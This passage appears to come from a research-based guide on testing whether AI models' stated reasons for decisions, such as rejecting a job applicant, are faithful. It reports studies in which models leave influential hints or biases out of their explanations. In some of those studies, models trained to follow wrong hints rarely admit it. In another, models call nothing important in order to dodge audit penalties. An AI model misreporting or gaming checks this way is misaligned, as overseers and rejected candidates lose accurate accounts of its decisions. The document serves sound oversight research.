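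Questions about patterns therefore have to wait until afterwards, as do most questions that arise from a complaint. By then the model can easily produce a reason that merely fits the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives some guidance on how to ask. It compared three ways of asking models to edit a text they had classified so that their own verdict would change. Continuing the original conversation produced the most successful edits in 12 of 20 settings. The advantage is modest, but asking this way takes little extra effort.

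The explanation should be tested in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) insist on this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* because a model that can see its earlier verdict may be biased by it. The company would ask the hiring model about the rejection in the original session, if that session is still available, and then submit the altered application in a new one.

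### Which record

Model developers, deployers and candidates see different records of the same decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts these records into four access tiers, ordered by how close they are to the model's computation.

| Tier | What the overseer sees | What can go wrong on the way from the tier above |
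|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations (the numbers a model computes between input and output) and the causal pathways through them | |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The text the model generates before its answer | The trace can leave out or misstate what influenced the answer |
| III. Processed trace | A summary or a filtered version of the trace | Hedges, changes of direction and self-corrections can disappear, while unsupported claims and a false air of coherence creep in |
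| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | Clarity, company policy or persuasion can take priority over accuracy |

Suppose the hiring model's raw trace noted that the candidate had no certificate but had taken a foreign course that might be equivalent. The summary could shorten this to "lacks the required certificate", and the letter to the candidate might mention only "essential criteria". The chance that the foreign course counted was the candidate's best ground for appeal, and it would be lost at the third tier. Li and colleagues present their account of these later losses as a warning rather than a finding because their experiments cover only the first two tiers.

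Most deployers can't choose freely among the tiers. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are available to download) can inspect all four. According to Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text and offers summaries through its developer interface instead. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that three models were returning empty summaries under one setting. A deployer should check that the record exists before promising it.

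Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a customer who never sees the original can't verify this. Both companies can send customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The copies are meant for continuing conversations, not for audits, but a deployer that stored them might preserve evidence that the developer could open later. If an overseer asks for the private reasoning in the reply, several of Anthropic's current models may refuse, so it is better to ask for facts and rules.

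Even a company that published the raw trace to justify a decision could be publishing invalid reasoning, though the decision itself was correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models working on grade-school mathematics often reached correct answers through invalid traces, especially on harder problems. This happened even though no monitor was reading the traces and the models had no incentive to disguise them.

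Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every claim about a model's reasoning. They argue for this standard from two case studies in which evidence for one property didn't establish another. The statement lists the property claimed, the tier and the particular record examined, and each link needed to get from that record to the conclusion, with each link labelled as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion with an unsupported link is not licensed, and one that depends on an assumption is licensed only conditionally. If the recruiter has only the model's user-facing explanation, the claim "the model rejected the candidate for lack of a certificate" is at best conditionally licensed until someone tests it.

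### Whether a model can explain itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the explanations models give of their own outputs are not really explanations. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the reply is "simply another execution of the language model", which generates text that looks like an explanation without access to the parameters or activations that produced the answer. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, since both are still outputs.

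Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases.

Sarkar is right that a model's account of itself has no special authority, but the account can still be accurate without access to the underlying process. Sarkar goes too far in saying that such an account cannot reflect the process at all. Someone who has watched a manager turn down forty applicants may be able to say correctly what the manager is looking for, without access to the manager's thoughts. "This candidate would have won with the certificate" is a prediction, and the overseer can test it wherever it came from. In the lawyers' case, ChatGPT's claim that legal databases held the cases was also easy to test, and the lawyers should have searched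 the databases.

Kalyvas and colleagues similarly regard the edits that models propose as useful evidence about behavior, provided that someone checks them. Their results don't show that models can introspect, since any competent reader can guess that replacing "terrible" with "great" will turn a negative film review into a positive one. But a good guess is still useful to an overseer who wants to know what drives a decision.

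Sarkar's objection doesn't apply to justifying reasons, because the strength of an argument for requiring the certificate depends on its premises, not on who or what wrote it. Sarkar accepts this, and suggests that a model should disclaim any ability to explain its own behavior and then offer arguments for and against its answer. The objection is also weaker against a reasoning trace, because the trace can shape the answer. But where a stated reason can't be tested at all, Sarkar's conclusion seems right, and the overseer should give that reason almost no weight as evidence of what influenced the decision.

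### What a testable answer contains

An overseer can't test "poor overall fit" as a reason for rejecting a candidate. An answer to "why this candidate and not that one?" is easier to check because it must include a difference between the two applications. It should also include what would have happened without that difference.

When a question involves a threshold, models are unreliable at identifying what would have changed their answer. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to make predictions from a few facts, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They collected each model's prediction for every combination of facts in the dataset, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one. They then asked the models what would have changed their predictions. OpenAI's o3 always gave a change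 that worked, but it was often larger than necessary. When the prediction had to move from below $1.5 million to above it, 46% of o3's answers were the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

Asking for the smallest possible change caused the opposite problem. On an income-prediction task, the average share of proposed changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. On all three tasks, every model found the smallest change in less than a third of cases.

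More capable models didn't do clearly better in that study, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues found that size mattered a great deal. Across ten models from two open-weight families, each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that reversed the model's verdict. Both findings could be true, because a larger model may be better at finding a change that works without knowing where the threshold lies. Both studies used models well behind today's best, so the figures may be out of date. A cautious overseer would still ask the model only which fact mattered and in which direction, and then find any threshold by testing. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a certificate, has no threshold to find, but if the model cites too little experience, the overseer can add a year at a time until the verdict changes.

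Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence for their verdict before editing the text. The resulting edits were smaller and closer to the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they reversed the verdict less often. An answer can therefore look more sensible while becoming less accurate, so an overseer shouldn't decide how to word a demand by how convincing the answers sound.

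The answer should also quote the rule that makes the fact relevant, along with any exceptions. Baum and colleagues (2026) treat reasons as defaults that further facts can defeat. For example, a researcher's agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, unless the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Similarly, if the certificate rule has an exception for equivalent foreign qualifications and the answer doesn't mention it, the candidate can't tell whether anyone considered it. For the same reason, the answer should list what counted in the candidate's favor and explain why it didn't prevail.

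Finally, the model should indicate roughly how close the decision was, which can also be tested. Mayne and colleagues gave one model 50 rewordings of the same task and found that its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the point where the verdict changed. If a model calls a rejection clear-cut but the result changes whenever someone rephrases the instructions, its description was wrong.

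### A weak and a strong demand

A weak demand to the hiring company might be a single sentence: "Explain why the model rejected this candidate." A stronger one, where A is the rejected candidate and B the successful one, could read:

1. Name a fact about A that, if it alone had been different, would have put A ahead of B. If there is no such fact, say so.
2. State whether changing A's age or removing the gap in A's employment would have altered the result.
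3. Quote the rule that makes the fact in item 1 relevant, with its date and any exceptions. State whether B satisfies it.
4. List what counted in A's favor and explain why it did not prevail.
5. State how often the model would reach the same result if it compared A and B again, and what missing information could change it.
6. For each answer, identify the record it comes from and when someone wrote it or a model generated it.
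7. State whether the company defends the rule and the result, and name the person who answers for both.

The model can draft answers to items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the company should treat as predictions to test. The company has to answer the other items itself.

"The candidate lacks the required certificate" fully satisfies the weak demand, whether the decision was based on the missing certificate, the candidate's age was the reason, or the model never saw the page with the certificate on it. People can check only whether the certificate is missing. "Other applicants had more relevant experience" would also satisfy the demand, as would a paragraph that praises the candidate and then expresses regret.

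Under the strong demand, the company must give the same reason and also commit to claims that an overseer can check. It might say that A would have beaten B with the certificate, that age and the employment gap made no difference, that the advertisement required the certificate and B has one, and that the model would reach the same result nine times out of ten. An overseer can look at B's application, add a certificate to A's, change A's date of birth and run the comparison ten more times.

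A model that rejected A because of age could still generate this answer. The strong demand makes a false answer easier to expose, but it doesn't make the model honest. It can also mislead when the missing certificate and A's age were each enough to get A rejected. Adding the certificate would then leave A in second place, even though its absence was a real reason. Changing only the age, as in item 2, would make no difference either, so the overseer would have to change both at once.

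Answering seven questions about every applicant would also be expensive, and few people would read the results. Baum and colleagues warn against systems that produce a million justifications no human can read. The company could require all seven answers only for appeals and a random sample of rejections. But it would have to keep the applications, the instructions and access to the same version of the model for every case, because it can't know which candidates will appeal.

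## Testing whether a stated reason affected the decision

A company that answers the strong demand commits itself to the prediction that, with the certificate, the rejected candidate would have beaten the successful one. A counterfactual test checks this kind of prediction by changing one feature of the input and seeing whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal computation, so a deployer that only rents a model can run it. But the test is easy to do badly. The decision may change by chance, or because almost any edit would have changed it. It may also stay the same even though the stated reason did affect it.

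### Running the test on the rejected candidate

The test has five steps:

1. Save the decision, the stated reason, both applications, the instructions and the exact version of the model.
2. Run the original comparison many times in new sessions, and count how often the model picks the rejected candidate.
3. Add the missing certificate, leave everything else alone, and run the comparison the same number of times.
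4. Make a control edit by putting an irrelevant line of about the same length in the same place, such as a swimming certificate, and run the comparison again.
5. Change facts that the model did not name, such as the candidate's date of birth, and run it again.

The stated reason passes if the required certificate helps the candidate much more than the swimming certificate does.

Repetition matters because models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same two applications can produce different winners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, give a formula for a similar problem. They define a factor's influence, Δ, as the probability that the model's answer changes when someone replaces that factor with another value. An overseer can estimate Δ by making n replacements and taking the share that change the answer, and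 the variance of this estimate is Δ(1 − Δ)/n. If the true influence is 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.29 with three replacements, which is too imprecise to be much use for judging one application, and 0.05 with 100.

The table below uses invented counts for two imaginary versions of the hiring case. The company runs each comparison 100 times and swaps the order of the two applications halfway through, in case the model favors whichever comes first.

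| Version of the rejected candidate's application | Times chosen, case 1 | Times chosen, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Required certificate added | 64 | 17 |
| Swimming certificate added | 16 | 16 |
| Date of birth moved 20 years later | 13 | 58 |

In case 1, the required certificate has an effect 48 percentage points larger than the control edit, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the certificate clearly matters. In case 2, the difference is one point, with a margin of about 10. The certificate might still have a small effect there, but it can't be the main reason for the rejection. Changing the date of birth makes a large difference, yet the model's explanation doesn't include it.

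Ten runs of each version would not be enough. The model might choose the candidate six times out of ten with the required certificate and twice with the swimming certificate, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Skipping the last step and testing only the factors a model named is risky when the model is rewarded for accurate reports. Zhang and colleagues show that if the checks go mainly to factors the model calls important, each factor it names exposes it to a penalty for random error, so it can score better by calling nothing important. Five commercial models did this when the researchers spelled out how they would be scored. The remedy is to reserve some checks for factors chosen without regard to the model's report. The hiring company also needs these checks for a simpler reason, since evidence that the certificate mattered doesn't rule out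 that age mattered too.

Some influences are too small to find in a single application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for them by testing seven models on thousands of job, loan and university applications. For each attribute, they made two versions of every application, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed it. They counted only the pairs in which the model's two decisions differed. If the attribute has no effect, each version should get the better decision in about half of these pairs, and a standard statistical test (McNemar's) measures how far the results depart from an even split.

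Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In hiring, QwQ-32B invited candidates with better Spanish to interviews about 4 points more often, also mostly without citing their Spanish. Effects of this size could change the outcome for many people, but one hundred runs on one application would probably miss them. Such an influence isn't necessarily unfair, since Spanish may be relevant to some jobs.

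### Supplying the fact that was missing

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a September 2026 test very similar to this one. The "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, mostly films and people, rather than job applicants. Rastogi gave a model four or six options, each with a short profile, and the model picked one. Rastogi then asked it which option it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile.

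In one case, the question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, borrowed from another film's profile with the title changed. The sentence was untrue, but that didn't matter for the test, since the model had complained only that the information was absent. (About a third of the specific complaints failed a much simpler check: the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.)

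Each question went through five conditions:

| Condition | Sentence added | Profile that received it |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | None | None |
| R1 | The missing fact | The option the model said it had ruled out |
| R2 | An irrelevant sentence of similar length | The option the model said it had ruled out |
| R3 | The missing fact | An option the model had not mentioned |
| R4 | An irrelevant sentence of similar length | An option the model had not mentioned |

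The models always took the most probable next token, which removed the random variation. In R0, all 1,264 choices were the same as before. In the film example, only R1 changed the answer. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason.

The clearest evidence that the missing fact mattered came from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing among four options. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected option after receiving the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The odds ratio was 3.57, and the result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. But the two sentences had the same effect on the choice in more than 90% of the roughly 380 cases. The comparison was not statistically significant for three other models (10 cases against 6)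 or for the first three models when they had six options (32 against 15).

The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence produced a switch to the rejected option but not to the unmentioned one in 36 cases, and the reverse in 9. This is probably because the option a model rules out is its second choice. Before any edit, the models gave that option about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a smaller push could put it in first place. However, Rastogi could not confirm this explanation, and a second measure, based on the probability of each option's letter instead of the written answer, pointed the other way.

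Even with that doubt, the result shows why the swimming certificate has to be added to the rejected candidate's own application. Any edit to a close runner-up's application might change the outcome, and an overseer who added only the required certificate would attribute that change to the stated reason, even if any other edit would have had the same effect.

Rastogi's main finding has other weaknesses. The sentences with the missing fact read more naturally than the irrelevant ones. In the third of cases where the two were most similar in naturalness, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of the software that read the answers also recorded the wrong choice in 17% of the responses that could be checked, picking the option the model had just rejected. Uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four. A company that searches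 a model's replies for candidates' names could easily make the same mistake. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

### What models leave out and what they overstate

Larger models also give explanations that only partly match what affects their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in September 2026. Each model played a professional, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage system, and chose whether to inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. Tafveez varied the penalty for inspecting the evidence, how likely a problem was, how severe it would be, and how the prompt described the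 evidence. The models explained every decision in a few sentences.

Tafveez then took cases in which a model had declined to look, changed one thing, and recorded whether the model now looked and whether its new explanation mentioned the change. Each model had between 23 and 45 cases, except where the table shows none.

| Change | Decisions that flipped | Explanations that mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
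| Made looking free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Made the possible problem more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| Raised the probability of a problem to 70% | GPT-5.5 19%, o3 9%, Opus 4.8 66%, Sonnet 4.6 30% | Sonnet 4.6 92–97% |
| Removed the duty to fix any problem found | GPT-5.5 0%, o3 64%, Sonnet 4.6 8%, no cases for Opus 4.8 | Often left out |
| Described the evidence as a report that might exist, instead of loose background records | 48–80% | 20–68% |

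The explanations were good evidence about cost and severity, since they named these factors and the factors changed the models' decisions. The most worrying omission is in the last row. Calling the evidence a report gave the models no new information about the probability or severity of a problem, yet it reversed roughly half to four-fifths of the selected decisions, and many explanations did not mention it. A reader of those explanations would think the models were only weighing costs against risks.

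The opposite error appeared when the probability of a problem was raised. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned the higher probability but changed its decision in less than a third of cases. This is weaker evidence of a false explanation, because mentioning a factor doesn't mean claiming that it determined the decision. A manager could honestly write, "A problem is likely, but it would be trivial, so I won't pay to look." The models did skip the evidence most often when the possible problem was trivial. Still, nearly all their explanations described a calculation of expected costs and benefits, and in many such calculations, raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% ought to matter a great deal.

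The percentages don't show how often these factors decide cases in general, because Tafveez chose cases that each change might affect. Overall, describing the evidence differently left the decision unchanged in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios. The new description also required small changes to the sentences about probability and severity, so its effect wasn't perfectly isolated. But a rejected candidate is often a close second, and such changes seem to have the most effect when the decision is close. The hiring company should therefore test the layout and phrasing of an application as well as the facts in it.

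### Hints planted in exam questions

Another method starts with an influence on the decision instead of the stated reason. Researchers add something to the prompt that they expect to change the model's decision, confirm that it did, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In April 2025, Anthropic published results from using this method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, an answer placed in what looked like file data, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorized-access hint, the rates were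 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a preference for short answers.

The researchers also trained Claude on harder math and coding problems, expecting it to rely on its trace more and so disclose more. Disclosure rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most scenarios they admitted it less than 2% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the questions were artificial, and easy enough that the models may not have needed their traces.

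Those percentages describe two early reasoning models, and later ones have done better. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) reports a similar test of 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer to the one it suggested in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more likely to acknowledge the hint than smaller ones.

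How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access and 77.7% of those that revealed what an automated grader expected, but 53.9% of the professor's suggestions and 35.5% of the hints that said the model had given the same answer before. An overseer might therefore expect a model to disclose something that looks like cheating more readily than it discloses ordinary social pressure. In hiring, a manager's casual remark that one candidate "seems great" is closer to social pressure.

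Young's study also shows how much these figures depend on the method of measurement. Its figure for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies judged the traces differently. Within Young's study, a second way of scoring the same traces raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's suggestions from 53.9% to 97.3%. The stricter judge assessed whether the trace relied on the hint, while the second method began by searching for telltale phrases. A trace that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently worked out could pass one test and fail the other.

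In a rougher count based on keywords, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the models may have left out the hint because the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. Either way, a candidate who sees only the final explanation wouldn't learn about such an influence.

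Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does report. They argue that a short text can't report everything that influenced a large computation, and that many omissions therefore only show that the trace is incomplete. If so, a model that generates several traces for the same question should sometimes mention the hint. With one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned a hint from a professor was close to 90%. For two other small models, it stayed below 50%. Extra traces hardly helped any of the three models when the hint was an answer hidden in file data or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly by changing the arguments in the trace, so a trace that omits the hint may still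 help produce the answer.

The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether traces influence decisions, but it matters less to the rejected candidate. If age and the missing certificate both counted, an explanation that mentions only the certificate leaves out the reason the candidate most needs to know. An overseer also normally receives only one trace rather than 16.

Hint experiments are also limited to the influences that someone thought to plant, and they provide evidence about disclosure only when the hint changes the model's answer. In Young's study, each model changed its answer to match the hint in only 20% to 45% of runs on average.

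### Training models to describe their own computations

If models often misreport what influenced them, developers could train them to report it better, using the results of tests like these as the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of experiment. They removed a hint from a question and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. They replaced some of the model's internal activations with those from a different sentence, for example putting what it had computed for "Rome" into a sentence about Paris, and recorded the new output. They also identified what kind of text, such as city names, activates a particular internal feature. Then they trained a copy of the model to predict these results.

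They trained a different model on the same explanations to test whether models have "privileged access", meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that another model lacks. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, would change its answer and what the new answer would be.

| Model giving the explanation | After removing a hint | After replacing activations |
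|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, but the answer actually changed in about half. Qwen was also better than Llama at explaining Qwen's behavior, as we would expect if a model has privileged access to its own workings.

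However, the advantage may come more from similarity between models than from being the same model. When the researchers had different models describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the slightly older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, at least until they gave it extra help matching the smaller model's activations to its own. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes a similar finding from earlier work on judgments about language, in which similarity between models explained most of the advantage of self-reports.

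In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard. They argue that a test can show privileged access only if it is impossible to pass from the input alone. They re-examined two experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. They add that even privileged access would not establish introspection in the strong sense. For example, a model uses its internal states to label a film review as positive, but nobody would say that it is examining them.

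An overseer can leave that argument to researchers and test a self-report's predictions, as with any other explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations of the same answers by models from other families. The models' own explanations better predicted how they would behave. That is encouraging, but training a model to explain itself can also change how it makes decisions, so it may learn to describe how it made them before the training.

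Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behavior while penalizing changes in that behavior, but some of its behavior still changed. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time on questions with hints and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better. In the model trained with the penalty, internal changes that shifted an answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, which suggests that the two share some computation.

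A model can also learn to predict what influenced its decision without learning to mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this but still struggled to mention the word when explaining the decision. The researchers then rewarded them for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 would be perfect. The effect of training on random words carried over to phrases expressing a user's opinion in only one of the models, and only weakly.

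This supports asking directly whether a different age would have changed the result, as the strong demand does. But a model trained to report planted words might not report a candidate's age. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a related failure, in which ordinary training produced reports that bypassed the internal signal they were supposed to describe, and changing the signal during training fixed this.

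Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now use, and Li, Guo and colleagues themselves say that high-stakes uses always require more rigorous checks. For now, trained self-reports are probably most useful for suggesting which facts to test first.

### What a counterfactual test cannot settle

Repeated runs show how a model tends to decide, but the candidate is complaining about one decision. In case 1 of the invented example, the model still rejected the candidate in 36 of 100 runs with the certificate. The recruiter can truthfully write, "You would probably have been chosen with the certificate," but she can't be sure that the certificate would have changed the original decision.

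Some facts are also hard to change on their own. A model can infer a candidate's age from a graduation year or from a list of jobs going back to 1990. If changing the date of birth has no effect, the date itself doesn't matter, but age still might. Changing the graduation year and deleting the early jobs would hide the candidate's age better, but it would also remove experience, so the overseer couldn't tell whether age or experience had mattered. The best option may be to try several imperfect edits and see whether the results support the same conclusion.

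A stated reason can pass the test and still misdescribe how the model used the fact. Suppose the certificate has existed for only ten years, so most people who hold it are young. The model might favor it because the advertisement requires it or because it suggests youth, and adding it would help the candidate either way. The overseer could check by deleting the requirement from the advertisement. If the certificate still helps just as much, the requirement probably wasn't the reason.

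The hardest case is the one already raised about the strong demand, in which the missing certificate and the candidate's age were each enough for a rejection. Here are invented counts for it, again out of 100 runs:

| | Original date of birth | Later date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 10 | 12 |
| Certificate added | 13 | 70 |

The certificate alone adds three selections and the later date of birth alone adds two, so an overseer who never tested both changes together might wrongly conclude that the stated reason was false and that the model treated age fairly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which changes one factor at a time, can't detect such combinations.

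Testing every combination is impractical when there are many facts. Ten facts, each either changed or left alone, produce 1,024 versions of an application, and each version needs many runs. Testing every pair takes 45 versions. A company with a small budget could start by pairing the stated reason with each ground on which it is forbidden to reject people, such as age, sex or religion. That would catch the model in the table, but it would miss a model that had three reasons for the rejection, each sufficient on its own.

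## Testing whether explanations help an overseer predict and detect behavior

A counterfactual test takes hundreds of runs to check one rejection, so a company with thousands of applicants will test only a few rejections. For the rest, its recruiters will rely on the model's explanations. They might use an explanation to predict how the model will treat the next applicant. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. Recruiters might also use an explanation to notice that the model has treated the current applicant badly. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can detect a given property of a system's behavior, such as a bias against older applicants, from the available records.

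A faithful explanation can still fail to help an overseer predict or detect behavior. If the hiring model writes forty pages about an application, and one sentence on page 31 correctly lists a 1988 graduation year as a point against the candidate, a recruiter with five minutes to read won't find it.

A false explanation can also help an overseer predict behavior. Suppose the model rejects applicants because of their graduation years but gives "overqualified" as the reason. Most people who graduated in the 1980s have held senior posts, so a recruiter who believes the explanation will predict most of the rejections correctly. She will be wrong only about unusual applicants, such as a 60-year-old who has never managed anyone.

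### Predicting the next decision

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives a way to measure how much an explanation helps with prediction. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and has to predict how the first model will answer a similar question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

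NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a recruiter might correctly predict 70 of the hiring model's next 100 verdicts without explanations and 79 with them. She gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.30. Someone who improved from 90 to 93 would also score 0.30, because she gained 3 of a possible 10. An NSG of 1 means explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make prediction worse.

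People may predict a model's behavior from what they know about the world instead of from its explanation, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out. This is why the prediction without the explanation matters. A predictor has the same general knowledge both times, so the difference between its two scores should mostly reflect the explanation.

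The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including some of the best available at the time. The questions came from seven datasets. Most asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company or whether a patient had heart disease, and one dataset consisted of moral dilemmas. The researchers paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that artificial edits can produce, such as a patient who could not medically exist. Changing two facts can also expose some of the combined effects that single edits miss. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictor models.

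Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations cut the predictors' errors by about a third.

Results varied widely around these averages. The average NSG was 42.8% on a dataset about diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

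A failed prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was false, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is hard to predict even when its explanations are honest. The researchers estimated that, given how often Qwen3-32B changed its own answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. The actual figure was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

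The study also shows that an explanation can help even if it comes from a model that didn't make the decision. Models' own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, but only slightly. The gap was largest for GPT-5 models, whose NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's, so an outsider's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A recruiter who finds the hiring model's explanations helpful has therefore learned little about whether they are faithful.

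A more serious problem appears when the model changes its answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to the reasoning traces of three small models. The traces helped on average, but when the similar question led to a different answer, seeing the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A predictor that knew each model's usual answers would have gained 6 to 10 points in those cases. A rejected candidate wants to know what would have changed the verdict, and on this evidence, explanations help least with that. An overseer who uses NSG should calculate it separately for cases where the decision changed.

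### People with and without explanations

Those studies used other language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 human volunteers. Each volunteer read a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and the answer that a "robot" (GPT-4) had given. They then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote down how they had reached their prediction. Afterwards they did this again with GPT-4's explanation in front of them.

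The explanations made people much more confident, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The change in accuracy depended on the kind of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up supplied extra background facts, but fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up.

The study was small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The volunteers always saw the explanation second, so some of their extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is large enough to worry about. A recruiter who has read a clear explanation may feel she understands the model even though she can predict its behavior barely better than before.

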